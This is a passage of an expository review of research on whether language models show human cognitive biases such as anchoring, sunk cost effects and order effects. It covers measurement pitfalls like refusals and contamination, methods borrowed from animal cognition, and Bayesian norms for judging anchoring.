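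Among the answers that remained, the named versions showed modest favoritism. But refusals can distort this measure. If a model would favor its own group in 50 of 100 runs when it always answered, but refuses in 24 of those 50, researchers who drop the refusals will find favoritism in 26 of 76 answers, or 34%. If the 24 refusals all come from the other 50 runs, they will find it in 50 of 76, or 66%. Researchers cannot tell from the remaining answers which way the refusals shifted the rate. Ott and colleagues raised the same kind of objection to comparing only the animals that were still waiting.

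Refusals are also easy to miss. Bose's software at first recorded them as formatting errors because it did not recognize the curly apostrophes in the model's apologies. A limit on answer length had a similar effect in Tian's study, where nearly half of one model's responses contained no usable rating and two models that write out their reasoning before answering returned almost nothing.

### Whether a learned pattern can still be a bias

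Defenders of the attribution can accept much of this but deny that learning a bias from text makes it less real. People also learn some of their biases from their culture. If Arkes and Ayton are right about the rule "don't waste", the human sunk cost effect comes partly from what parents and teachers say, but it still counts as a bias. By the same standard, a model that learned the rule from books and applies it to unfamiliar decisions has a stable disposition.

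This reply works better for some kinds of learning than for others. If a model knows how Asch's subjects behaved and conforms only when the prompt names Asch, it has learned a fact about an experiment. But a model could also acquire a tendency to conform from reading millions of ordinary conversations in which people give way to a majority, and it should then conform even in situations that nobody would associate with psychology. In Bose's experiments, gpt-oss-120B behaved like the first kind of model.

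Lin argues that even a reliable tendency may not be a psychological disposition. A model that always scores as cautious may be reproducing the most common attitude in its training text, so its scores can be consistent without measuring caution. This is a good objection to inferring a human-like cause. If the model also chooses cautiously in new tasks, and not just on a questionnaire, the objection is weaker against the claim that it has a disposition to do so, because the origin of a tendency does not determine how widely it applies.

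Large studies give the defenders some support. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases, using 220 scenarios written by psychologists and 2.8 million responses. Every model was susceptible, at average rates between 17.8% and 57.3%. The variety of scenarios is better evidence than the number of responses, because it makes a quirk of one prompt an unlikely explanation. But more detailed prompts usually reduced the biases, by up to 14.9%, so wording still mattered.

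Huang and colleagues found patterns of activity inside models that distinguished biased answers from unbiased ones, and reduced the biases by 26% to 32% by altering that activity. This suggests the biases involve something more lasting than a reaction to one phrase. But a model could have learned these patterns from its training text, so the result does not rule out contamination.

### What would count against the simpler explanation

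Some results count against the idea that models merely repeat what textbooks say about people. Malberg and colleagues found a preference for change, which is the reverse of the textbook result. The models' tendency to answer "no" to moral questions was also not shared by people. Neither result helps to establish a *human* bias, but both show that models can have systematic tendencies that they did not copy from reports of experiments.

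Skeptics can protect their explanation by broadening it. They can say the model memorized the old content if an effect disappears with new content, and that it learned a general script if the effect grows, as framing did. Both explanations may be true, but together they fit almost any result. To make the script explanation testable, skeptics have to specify beforehand what will trigger the script. If they specify the name, then an equally large effect without the name, or with the wrong one, counts against their explanation.

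The prompt-wording explanation is easier to test. An effect would count strongly against it if the effect kept the same direction across many independently written scenarios, with option order and labels counterbalanced, and remained clear when researchers treated each scenario as one observation. Refusals would also have to be rare or equally common in the compared conditions, though equal rates would not guarantee that the model was refusing the same kinds of cases.

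Contamination is harder to exclude, because nobody can list everything a model was trained on. Researchers could run a new experiment on people after a model's training has ended, choosing conditions in which existing theories do not predict how the bias will change. If the model's bias then grew and shrank in the same conditions as people's, the model could not have copied the result from its training text. Developers could also train two otherwise identical models, one on text without any descriptions of psychology experiments. If both showed the same bias, those descriptions could not be the cause, although the models might still have learned the bias from other human writing.

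## The view that models should be tested as animals are

Defenders of the behavioral view and skeptics explain a model's answers differently, but both usually rely on tests designed for people. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, argue that such tests can mislead when the subject is not human, either by making a model seem to have an ability it lacks or by hiding one it has. Animal researchers have dealt with both mistakes for over a century, and Voudouris and colleagues want AI researchers to adopt the same methods.

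Early studies concluded that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects. An experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward. Later research suggested that the moving container had distracted them, and dogs did well on other tests of the same ability.

Language models' trouble with adding large numbers is a similar case. Models receive text in chunks called tokens, and a common number such as 100 can be a single token, so a long number may be split in awkward places. Models did much better when researchers reduced this problem. Image recognition programs illustrate the opposite mistake. Some named objects as accurately as people but failed on images altered too slightly for people to notice.

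### Lessons from apes and infants

In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams tried to teach apes a human language. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how this research went wrong, as a warning to researchers who claim that AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". She seemed to have invented a name for the swan, but researchers had not worked out how often an apt combination would occur by chance.

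Herbert Terrace had hoped that his chimpanzee Nim would learn language, and he recorded and counted Nim's signs. The videos showed trainers unknowingly prompting the signs they expected. One of Nim's utterances was 16 signs long, but it mostly repeated "give", "orange", "me" and "eat", as one would expect from an animal that kept signing until food arrived.

Llama 3.1's remark about the $500 it had already invested in chips is the same kind of evidence as "water bird". To interpret it, researchers need to know how often the model gives such reasons, and whether it also gives them when it has lost nothing. Summerfield and colleagues also warn against using perfect behavior as the baseline, because a model's answers vary for many uninteresting reasons. In a study of bias, a better baseline is a subject that makes errors without the bias, such as the program that chose at random in Malberg and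 colleagues' tests.

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 lecture, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell proposes six principles drawn from research on animals and infants. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human traits in other things, test rival explanations, vary the test materials, investigate how the subject reaches its answers, distinguish ability from performance, and study failures as closely as successes. Mitchell thinks testing rival explanations is perhaps the most important of these, and that AI researchers largely neglect it.

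One of her examples is a 2007 experiment in which infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. One character pushed the climber up and another pushed it down, and almost all the infants then reached for the helper. In 2012 another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scene. When they varied which scenes had a bounce, the infants preferred the character whose scene had one. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the new scenes had made the climber's goal harder to recognize. In 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

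Prompts can contain accidental differences too. If only one version of a sunk cost story mentions $10 million, the large number itself could affect the answer. A matched control would mention the same sum in another role, such as the value of the company's headquarters.

### Transitive inference in GPT-4o

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tried the animal researchers' approach on transitive inference, which means concluding that A is bigger than C because A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. Researchers have studied it in many animals, including rats and wasps. GPT-4o answered simple questions of this kind perfectly, so Rane and colleagues removed features that might have been helping it.

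In their first experiment, Rane and colleagues gave GPT-4o a prompt with six pairs that linked seven items in order of size, and asked it to compare every possible pair. The items were animals in their true order, animals in reverse order, or random strings of characters. The researchers also replaced "bigger than" with the symbol >, which should not matter to a subject that relies on the logic.

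The second experiment followed a standard procedure for testing animals and did not mention size. GPT-4o was given two words at a time, chose one and was told whether it was correct. The words had a hidden order from A to G, and in each neighboring pair the earlier word was always correct. After 60 trials, GPT-4o had to choose between words that had not appeared together, such as B and F. These test pairs left out A, which had always been correct, and G, which had always been wrong, because a subject could judge those words without working out any order.

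| Task | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple questions, such as A or C | 100% |
| Seven animals in true order | 97% |
| Seven random strings | 92% |
| Seven animals in reverse order | 78% |
| Words learned from feedback | 40%, about chance |

GPT-4o did better with meaningless strings than with animals in a false order, so unfamiliar items were not its main difficulty. Its knowledge of real animals probably interfered. People make a similar mistake, known as belief bias, when they judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

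Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no general ability for transitive inference, but the feedback experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems. B can beat C and C can beat D without B beating D, as in rock-paper-scissors. The inference that B beats D requires the words to have a fixed order, which the feedback alone does not establish. Telling GPT-4o that there was an order and repeating the test would show whether it failed to make the inference or only failed to assume an order.

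GPT-4o's errors in the first experiment resembled those of animals. People, pigeons and macaques find B and F easier to compare than B and D, although B and F are further apart in the chain, and GPT-4o was also more accurate on distant pairs. However, the most distant pairs in this experiment always contained an item from one end of the chain. An item that appears only on the "bigger" side is easy to judge, which may explain the resemblance.

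Animal researchers can describe a behavior by its effect when they don't know its cause. Adult meerkats bring injured prey to young pups, which then learn to handle it. Researchers call this *functional* teaching because it has the effect of teaching, whether or not the adults are aware of what the pups know. Rane and colleagues recommend the same label for models, so a "functional sunk cost effect" would mean only the response pattern, whatever its cause.

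### When a failure to find a bias misleads

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe two mistakes that come from judging models by human standards. One, which they call auxiliary oversight, is assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested, when some other demand of the test may have caused the failure.

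Hu and Frank tested whether models distinguish "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". The models often did better when they were scored on which sentence they gave the higher probability than when they were asked which sentence was better. Answering the question required an explicit judgment about grammar, which is a separate skill from using grammar correctly.

Side demands can hide a bias in the same way. Jev's answers to the airline problem showed no sunk cost effect, but its probabilities showed one. The number of answer options can also matter. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, tested whether an irrelevant number pulled models' answers toward it. When the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, had nine options, its answers shifted toward both low and high numbers on 66% of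 the questions. With two options this happened on only 2%, and on average the answers moved away from the numbers, which is the opposite of anchoring.

Bose's failure to find a sunk cost effect in gpt-oss-120B may also be partly due to the test. The prompts said that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. If this led the model to abandon nearly every project, past spending could make little difference. A closer choice between continuing and stopping would be a more sensitive test.

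Effects that run opposite to the human bias need similar care. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* reports that seven models tended in the opposite direction from humans on both framing and loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The reversal was larger for loss aversion, but its size varied so much among the five test items that it could be due to the choice of items. All seven models answered the same five items, so their agreement doesn't remove this doubt.

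Models can also fail because some problems require more steps than they can carry out before they start to answer. They may solve the same problems if they can write out their reasoning. In tests for biases, this limit often produces the error instead of hiding it. A model that gets the bat-and-ball problem wrong only when it must answer immediately is able to solve it, but may still have a bias, since most people who make the same mistake can do the arithmetic too.

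Side demands can be used to excuse any failure. Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT models letter puzzles, such as what pqrs should become if abc becomes abd. When they rearranged the alphabet, the models did much worse, while people did about as well as before. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting through the alphabet, which models do badly without software. This reply is reasonable because it makes a testable prediction, that models with a counting tool should do well on the rearranged puzzles.

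### Whether the mechanism has to be human

Millière and Rathkopf call the other mistake mechanistic chauvinism, which is denying that a model has an ability because the model works differently from people. A model can add if it has learned a general method of addition, even one that people don't use. Only looking up memorized sums is not enough, because the model would fail on new ones.

By the same reasoning, a model can have a stable disposition to honor sunk costs without having the human mechanism. But if someone claims that the bias has a similar cause in models and people, it is fair to ask for evidence about the mechanism. Attributing cognitive dissonance to a model also requires such evidence, because the definition of dissonance includes discomfort.

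One objection is that the human mechanism is the right standard, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learned from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a starting point. They object to definitions that require the physical make-up of a brain, because a computer would then fail by definition, whatever experiments showed.

### Swapping the training of two models

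Biologists separate the effects of inheritance and upbringing by cross-fostering, which means swapping young animals between parents. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) uses a similar method to test whether models' biases come from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, or from the instruction tuning that follows.

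To measure the effect of chance, they first tuned each of the two models three times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples. Bias scores varied somewhat between seeds. Scores averaged over the three seeds correlated at 0.49 and 0.59 with those of the developers' own tuned versions of the two models, so a study of one released model partly measures the effects of chance in its training.

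Itzhak and colleagues then tuned each of the two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on the other's instruction data as well as its own. With three seeds for each combination, this produced 12 tuned models, which they tested for 32 biases. To see which models had similar biases, they used a silhouette score, which is close to 1 when groups are clearly separate and close to 0 when they overlap. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014.

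On average, models with different pretraining were 12% further apart in their biases than models with the same pretraining. The difference for instruction data was 4%. Pretraining therefore mattered more, but even the pretraining groups overlapped heavily.

Instruction tuning also had a larger effect than the paper's title suggests. On one measure of belief bias, both models scored close to zero before tuning, but afterward T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. Most versions kept the direction of their original model when the instruction data changed. Tuning seems to have brought out a bias whose direction depended on pretraining, so neither stage was the sole cause. Cheung and colleagues' comparison of Llama 3.1 versions suggests that tuning plays a larger role in some biases.

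OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in training text, so the experiment is more like swapping young between two species than between two families. Itzhak and colleagues also used a form of tuning that needs less compute and changes less of the model, which could make pretraining look more important than it is. They found the same pattern in fully tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which reduces this worry.

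The comparison with cross-fostering is also limited because an animal inherits genes, whereas a pretrained model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Tracing a bias to pretraining therefore does not show whether it came from descriptions of psychology experiments or from ordinary writing.

### Altering activity inside a model

Researchers can also test what causes a bias by changing a model's internal activity. Millière and Rathkopf point out that some detectable patterns in that activity contribute little to what a model does, so finding a pattern that accompanies a bias does not show that it causes the bias.

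Owusu and colleagues looked for the connections that carry anchoring in two Qwen and two Llama models. They used 100 factual questions with nine numerical options, preceded by a sentence saying where a slot machine had stopped. In the matched control, a string of X's with the same number of tokens replaced the slot machine's number. They also varied the order of the options. For each prompt they calculated

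m = logit(correct) − logit(anchor)

where a logit is the model's raw score for an option before the scores become probabilities, and "anchor" is the option equal to the slot machine's number. If m is lower with the number than with the X's, the number has made its own option more competitive with the correct one.

Owusu and colleagues ranked the connections by their estimated contribution to this change. To check the ranking, they gave the model the control prompt, kept the activity in the top-ranked connections, and replaced the rest with activity from the prompt containing the number. If the top connections account for the effect, m should stay close to its control value.

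In the untuned Qwen model, the top 5% of connections preserved 92% of the difference in m for low numbers. In all four models, the top connections for low and high numbers overlapped by about two-thirds, and the ranking of connections for one worked almost as well for the other. This suggests that low and high numbers affect a model through largely the same process.

That process may not be much like human anchoring. The slot machine's number was always one of the nine options, so the models may have favored an option that repeated a number in the prompt. People's estimates move toward an anchor without necessarily reaching it. Removing the anchor from the options would show whether nearby values also become more likely.

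The important connections also changed with training. When Owusu and colleagues applied the instruction-tuned Qwen model's ranking of connections to the untuned model, the top 5% preserved only 29% of the difference for low numbers. So an explanation of anchoring in one version of a model may not apply to another.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, concluded that anchoring is "shallow", because words related to the anchor mattered mainly in a Llama model's early layers (stages of computation). But they traced only ten questions, all of which had already produced anchoring in that model. Owusu and colleagues also found that early layers mattered most in Llama, but that middle and later layers mattered more in Qwen.

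In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues reduced biases by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. Their success is evidence that the pattern can affect biased answers, but it doesn't establish that the same pattern normally produces them. Adding a random pattern of equal strength is a useful control, since any large disturbance might change the answers.

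### How far the comparison with animals holds

Chimpanzees and people are closely related, which gives some reason to expect a similar cause when they behave alike. Models have no such kinship with people, and they learned from human writing, which could make their answers human-like whatever happens inside them. Similar behavior is therefore weaker evidence of a similar cause in a model than in a chimpanzee. The controls do not depend on kinship, however, and animal researchers already use them on species as different as wasps and monkeys.

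Researchers can control experiments on models better than experiments on animals because models can be copied and reset. They cannot give two mice the same motivation, but they can start two identical copies of a model from texts that differ only in the past investment, although the copies still count as one subject. Assigning work histories at random also prevents the selection problem that Ott and colleagues identified in Restaurant Row.

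Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with apes fails in one respect, because AI systems improve so quickly. A study that includes every possible control may appear too late to have much influence. Researchers can reduce this problem by automating the controls and rerunning them on each new model, which they could not do with each new generation of chimpanzees.

The most serious difference between models and animals is that models have been trained on writing about the experiments. The horse Clever Hans could not have learned from Pfungst's book how to pass Pfungst's tests. Familiarity with an experiment can hide a bias as well as produce one. For example, a model that has learned to reject the sunk cost fallacy in textbook problems might still persist with a failing plan during ordinary work.

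Unfamiliar tasks reduce this risk but can introduce new side demands. GPT-4o had little to recognize in the words and feedback of Rane and colleagues' second experiment, but its poor score was also harder to interpret. Including an easier task in the same format helps. GPT-4o learned the neighboring pairs within three to five trials, so its failure on the new pairs was not because it couldn't follow the procedure.

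## Whether following an anchor is an error

Whether following an anchor is an error depends on what information the model already has and what grounds it has for relying on the number. Someone who has no idea what hotels cost in an unfamiliar city does well to start from the first price they hear, but would be wrong to let a roll of the dice influence the guess. The guess moves toward a number seen beforehand in both cases, and many anchoring experiments on language models record only that movement. The norm check therefore matters more for anchoring than for most biases.

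### The anchoring index

In 1995 Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman introduced a measure of anchoring that researchers still use. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), 53 people in their experiment first estimated various quantities without any anchor. Jacowitz and Kahneman took the 15th and 85th percentiles of these estimates as the low and high anchors, then tested 103 other people with them. The anchoring index is

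index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose the anchors are 100 and 500, and the median estimates are 200 and 396. The estimates differ by 196 and the anchors by 400, so the index is 196/400, or 0.49, which is about the human figure Bose uses for comparison. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. The index can be 1 even if nobody repeats an anchor, since medians of 250 and 650 would also differ by 400.

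The anchors in the 1995 experiment came from other people's estimates, so they carried some information. Participants who assumed that the experimenters had chosen sensible numbers had a reason to move their own estimates toward the anchors. The figure of 0.49 measures how far estimates moved, and perhaps only part of that movement was a mistake.

Bose measured the index for gpt-oss-120B and found that it was exactly 0 on general knowledge questions, whatever the persona and whether or not the prompt named the experiment. The index was between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities, so the model's estimates there followed the anchor almost completely. On 3% to 4% of the invented items, however, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger. These answers hardly affect the index because it uses medians.

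People usually fall between the two extremes. A test with equal numbers of questions about known facts and invented quantities could give gpt-oss-120B an average index of about 0.48, which would look human even though no single question produced a human-like response. *HumanStudy-Bench* reports a similar problem in simulations of human participants, where models' behavior split into extremes while people's behavior clustered around one value.

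### How much weight a number deserves

Suppose a subject treats the anchor as evidence. Before seeing it, the subject's best guess is m, with variance P, a measure of how uncertain the guess is. The anchor, a, is a noisy measurement of the same quantity, with variance S. If both kinds of uncertainty follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives the best estimate as

estimate = (1 − w)m + wa

w = P / (P + S)

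where w is the weight the anchor deserves. Two subjects who start with the same beliefs but see different anchors should give estimates that differ by w times the difference between the anchors. Dividing by that difference leaves w, so a perfectly rational subject's anchoring index is simply w.

The table gives some examples. A standard deviation is the square root of a variance, so the second row has P = S = 10,000.

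| Situation | Standard deviation of the subject's guess | Standard deviation of the anchor | Rational index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject nearly knows the answer | 10 | 100 | 0.01 |
| The subject has a rough idea | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| The subject knows almost nothing | 1,000 | 100 | 0.99 |
| The subject has a rough idea and the anchor is random | 100 | Unlimited | 0 |

Both of Bose's results follow from this formula without any bias. A model should ignore the anchor when it firmly knows the fact and rely on it when the question is about something invented. Bose gives this explanation and bias equal weight, and notes that telling them apart would require questions about things the model partly knows, which the study did not include. The human figure of 0.49 could also be rational if people considered the anchor about as reliable as their own guess.

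Whether the index is 0.3 or 0.7, a defender of the model can always find a value of S in the formula that makes the model's answers rational. That explanation is testable only if researchers fix the variances before they see the answers. A random number is the easiest case to judge because it carries no information about the quantity, so anyone with even a rough idea of the answer should give it no weight.

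Bose's paper does not give the wording of the anchoring prompts or their explanation of where the number came from. It describes the anchor as the model's only information about an invented quantity, which suggests that the prompts did not call the anchor random. If the prompts presented it as a plausible estimate, repeating it was sensible.

An early experiment on GPT-3 had a clearer version of this problem. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022) adapted 14 of the 15 questions from the 1995 study. It raised or lowered the true answer by a fixed percentage and put the result in the prompt as a bound, in the style of "the Mississippi river is longer than 700 miles". These statements were true, so a model that did not know the answer could improve its estimate by staying close to the bound.

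Lou and Sun compared different kinds of hint in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024). GPT-4's average index was about 0.45, against 0.61 in a human study that used the same questions. The GPT models followed expert opinions but showed no consistent response to irrelevant hints. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since only the expert opinions deserve weight. However, these models are now old, and finding no consistent response is weaker evidence than measuring an index close to zero.

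### Numbers described as random

The classic human experiment used an apparently random anchor. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman reported that people who saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25% for the share of African countries in the United Nations, while those who saw it stop at 65 gave a median of 45%. The index is 20/55, or 0.36. This is a better human baseline for error than 0.49, because people had no good reason to think that the number on the wheel was related to the answer.

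*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) examines a version of this question in six small models. The median shift was 7.17 points, or an index of 0.13. A model that had only memorized the famous result should have shifted by about 20 points. The study also used other pairs of anchors the same distance apart, so that its results would not depend on two numbers the models might have memorized.

A more direct test changes only the description of the anchor. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models 50 factual questions with anchors one and a half times or two-thirds of the true answer (1,350 or 600 for a true answer of 900). Some prompts described the anchor as the output of an unrelated random number generator and asked whether the answer was higher or lower. Others attributed the same number to a reliable reference source. Jhang calculated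 the index from logarithms so that questions about large and small quantities would count equally.

Qwen3-8B had an average index of about 0.95, and gpt-oss-120B about 0.04. Jhang does not label these two figures by source, but the context indicates that they are for the random anchors. If so, Qwen3-8B gave almost full weight to a number with no bearing on the answer. Not knowing the facts would not justify this, because a random number is uninformative even when no better source is available.

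This may still not have been human-like anchoring. An index so close to 1 suggests that Qwen3-8B was often repeating the anchor. In a later experiment on probability problems with answers from 0 to 100, 14 of its 32 answers matched a percentage stated in the problem. Jhang warns that such matches do not prove copying, but a general tendency to repeat numbers would explain both results. Counting how often the model repeated the random anchors exactly would help test this explanation.

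Jhang also asked for five weighted estimates instead of one. This lowered Qwen3-8B's index to about 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120B's to about 0.20. Asking for several estimates may force a model that copies the anchor to give other numbers too, while giving a model that would otherwise answer correctly more chances to include the anchor.

The low index for gpt-oss-120B has two possible explanations, since a model can ignore a random number because it is random or because it already knows the answer. Jhang acknowledges that a model that knows the answer may reasonably ignore the reliable source as well. In preliminary trials GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash knew so many of the answers that Jhang dropped the planned statistical tests of anchoring for them. Jhang did test Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120B for an effect of random anchors and did not detect one. Together with Bose's results, this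 leaves a gap for gpt-oss-120B:

| Type of question | Anchor with no reported explanation | Anchor described as random |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0 (Bose) | About 0.04 (Jhang) |
| Invented quantities | 0.90 to 1.01 (Bose) | No result |

Asking a model to estimate an invented quantity, with only a random number to go on, is a limited test of whether following an anchor is an error. The model has no good answer to give, so repeating the number is no worse than making up another. The informative cases are those in which the model knows something about the quantity but not enough to be sure.

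Some models respond to random numbers even when they could give a better answer, as one small Qwen model did in the slot machine experiment by Owusu and colleagues. That experiment used templates from Huang and colleagues' 2025 study of anchoring. Like psychologists, the study distinguished between asking the model to compare the answer with the anchor first and only showing it an irrelevant number. The first procedure is harder to interpret, because asking whether a river is longer than 700 miles can suggest that 700 is a reasonable guess. Jhang reports that Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and in those that reason before answering, as one would expect if those models knew more of the answers or handled irrelevant numbers better.

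Numbers inside pictures can have a large effect too. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) reports a test in which six models that accept images scored 700 pictures, each with one of six numbers from 0 to 10 embedded in it. The number accounted for 18% to 77% of the variation in a model's scores, even though the picture itself was a better basis for a score. But a number on a picture could look like a rating, so giving it some weight might be reasonable.

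The researchers also tested four wordings of the anchor on three of the models. An appeal to other people's opinions generally had the weakest effect, while another wording led one model to copy an anchor of 8 every time. This fits poorly with the rational explanation, since other people's opinions deserve weight. It does not rule that explanation out, because nobody measured the reliability the models assigned to each source.

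Even a clear error would not establish its cause, partly because psychologists disagree about what causes anchoring in people. One long-standing theory is that people start from the anchor and adjust toward a plausible answer but stop too early. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no evidence that people adjust in a single direction from the anchor.

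### The order of search results

Some researchers use "anchoring" for the effect of seeing one piece of evidence before another. Xiao and Yu tested this effect in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026). They invented small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that a model could not know the answers beforehand. One question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents supported the correct answer, Ines Ashdown, and two supported a wrong one, Maren Morrow.

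The first page of search results always contained one document for each candidate and one irrelevant document. Xiao and Yu swapped the positions of the two candidates' documents and changed nothing else on the page. The model could make three tool calls, counting both searches and opening documents.

Putting the wrong document first clearly increased wrong answers in nine of the ten models, by amounts ranging from 7.6 percentage points (GLM-5) to 66 points (MiniMax M2.5). The tenth, Claude Fable 5, returned so many empty responses that even the direction of its effect is uncertain. When Xiao and Yu also tested the models without a search tool, giving them all five relevant documents in full, they detected an order effect only in Qwen3-Next, of 7.5 points. The other nine models' effects passed a test for being within 5 points of zero.

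The two settings differed in more than the search, so the comparison doesn't establish that searching makes models prone to anchoring. After one search, a model had two calls left, just enough to open the two conflicting documents on the first page, which gave it one document for each candidate. With all the evidence in the prompt, it had three documents against two. Order may matter only when the evidence is tied. Xiao and Yu call the second setting a reference point and do not present it as a test of equal difficulty. They also shuffled the remaining documents separately for each order, and those runs came from an earlier stage of the project.

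A closer comparison would put the full text of the three documents from the first page directly in the prompt and swap the order of the same two. If the order effect remained, searching would not be needed to explain it. If it disappeared, the cause would be how models choose what to open or when to stop searching.

Stopping early seems to matter for some models. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in 43% of the 142 trials in which it didn't open the correct document, and in none of the 58 trials in which it did. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66% of the 181 trials in which it opened the correct document. Claude's errors look like a failure to gather evidence, while MiniMax's are closer to a judgment pulled toward whatever came first. Because these comparisons group trials by whether the model opened the correct document, they need the same caution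 as comparisons of mice that chose to keep waiting.

Overall, MiniMax chose the wrong candidate in about 69% of trials when the wrong document came first and about 3% when the correct one did. The two documents it could open carried equal weight, so a wrong answer was not necessarily a worse reading of them than a right one. The error lies in letting the order determine the choice, and the best response to such a tie may be to decline to choose. GLM-5 declined in 89% of the search trials, which limited how large its order effect could be. It also declined in about two-thirds of the trials with all the evidence, so its lack of an order effect there is little evidence of how well it weighed the documents.

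Ranking can also be informative. Ordinary search engines try to put the best result first, so giving the top result a little extra weight is reasonable in most searches, and the models had no indication that an experimenter had arranged this ranking. A prompt explaining that the order was random would remove this justification, just as a random source removes the justification for following a numerical anchor. Models may not make good use of such an explanation, since Brucks and Toubia found that it did not eliminate models' preferences for particular positions among answer options.

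This result fits a broad definition of anchoring, but there are no intermediate answers between Ashdown and Morrow, so researchers cannot calculate an anchoring index or tell from a single answer whether the pull was slight or strong. "Order effect" is a more accurate name. The size of the effect also depended on details of the search tool. For Opus 5, it was 7 points in the first version, 36 in the second and 26 in the final one, after changes to how the tool enforced the call limit and built the first page.

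### Controlling what the model knows

Researchers could settle whether a model's anchoring is an error by giving it a known amount of information. They might invent a mineral, ask for the weight of a crate of it, and supply a few measurements from a scale with a stated margin of error. If one measurement has variance V, the average of n independent measurements has variance V/n. Now suppose the anchor is one more reading from the same scale. With no other information about the crate, the weight it deserves is

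w = (V/n) / (V/n + V) = 1 / (n + 1)

A second version of the prompt would keep the number in the same place but describe it as the output of a random number generator. The rational index would then be 0 whenever the model had at least one real measurement.

| Real measurements supplied | Rational index if the anchor is another measurement | Rational index if the anchor is random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
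| 4 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0 |

The middle column tests whether the model can combine evidence at all. A model whose index is roughly right there and near zero in the last column is using numbers well, even if its index on some other test is similar to people's. If a model has the same index in both columns, it is ignoring where the number came from, which is an error in the last column. The researchers would have to generate the anchor independently of the crate's weight, not merely call it random, so that following it could not improve the estimate by accident.

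A third version could use the same number as the crate's serial number. If the estimates moved toward the serial number too, the model would probably be responding to any number in the prompt. The model should give its own estimate, so that it cannot pick the anchor from a list. The anchor should come before the measurements in half the prompts and after them in the other half. The researchers would also need many invented quantities, each counted as one observation, and prompts that do not mention anchoring.

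People could do the same task. The wheel of fortune result suggests that they would give the random number some weight, perhaps less as real measurements accumulated. If a model's index in the last column was also above zero and fell in the same way, the model would share a human error, and the pattern would be hard to attribute to sensible use of evidence.

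## Whether past investment keeps a model on a failing course

The norm for sunk costs is simpler than the one for anchors, since sunk costs should affect a decision only if they carry information about the future. It is hard, however, to build a test that varies past investment while keeping future prospects the same. Researchers have tried short written problems, a two-stage investment task, a game with changing offers and a search through documents. Their results range from no effect to a drop of more than 60 percentage points in how often a model changes course.

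### Written problems with an obvious answer

Bose reports the clearest null result. In 12 versions of the experiment, gpt-oss-120B decided whether to continue a project, with or without a sentence about money already spent. The difference in how often it continued was exactly zero in nine versions. In the other three it was one, two and three answers out of 160 per condition, or at most 1.9 percentage points. The difference in people is about 35 points.

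So many exact zeros suggest that the answers hardly varied. If a model continued at random half the time in both conditions, the two totals would match exactly in only about one in 22 comparisons. The model probably abandoned nearly all the projects, with or without the earlier spending, because the prompts described abandonment as more cost-effective. It could instead have had a fixed answer to each problem, continuing some projects and abandoning others. Bose's margin of error, an upper bound for an observed rate of zero, also fits near-total abandonment.

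Near-total abandonment can hide a bias. Suppose that past spending multiplies the odds of continuing by 4.3, which is enough to produce a 35-point gap when the choice is close. The same push has a much smaller effect on a model that would almost never continue anyway:

| Continues without past spending | Continues with past spending | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| 32.5% | 67.5% | 35.0 |
| 5% | 18.5% | 13.5 |
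| 1% | 4.2% | 3.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 |

In the last row, 160 answers would often include no decision to continue in either condition.

The null result is still evidence against a very strong sunk cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, though not against a moderate one. The airline story also had a fairly obvious answer, yet past spending multiplied the students' odds of saying yes by about 29. An effect that strong would raise a 1% rate to 23%, and Bose would have noticed it. It could have gone unnoticed if the model's starting rate was far below 1%. By Bose's account, Pagliaro also measured weak or negligible sunk cost effects in eight models.

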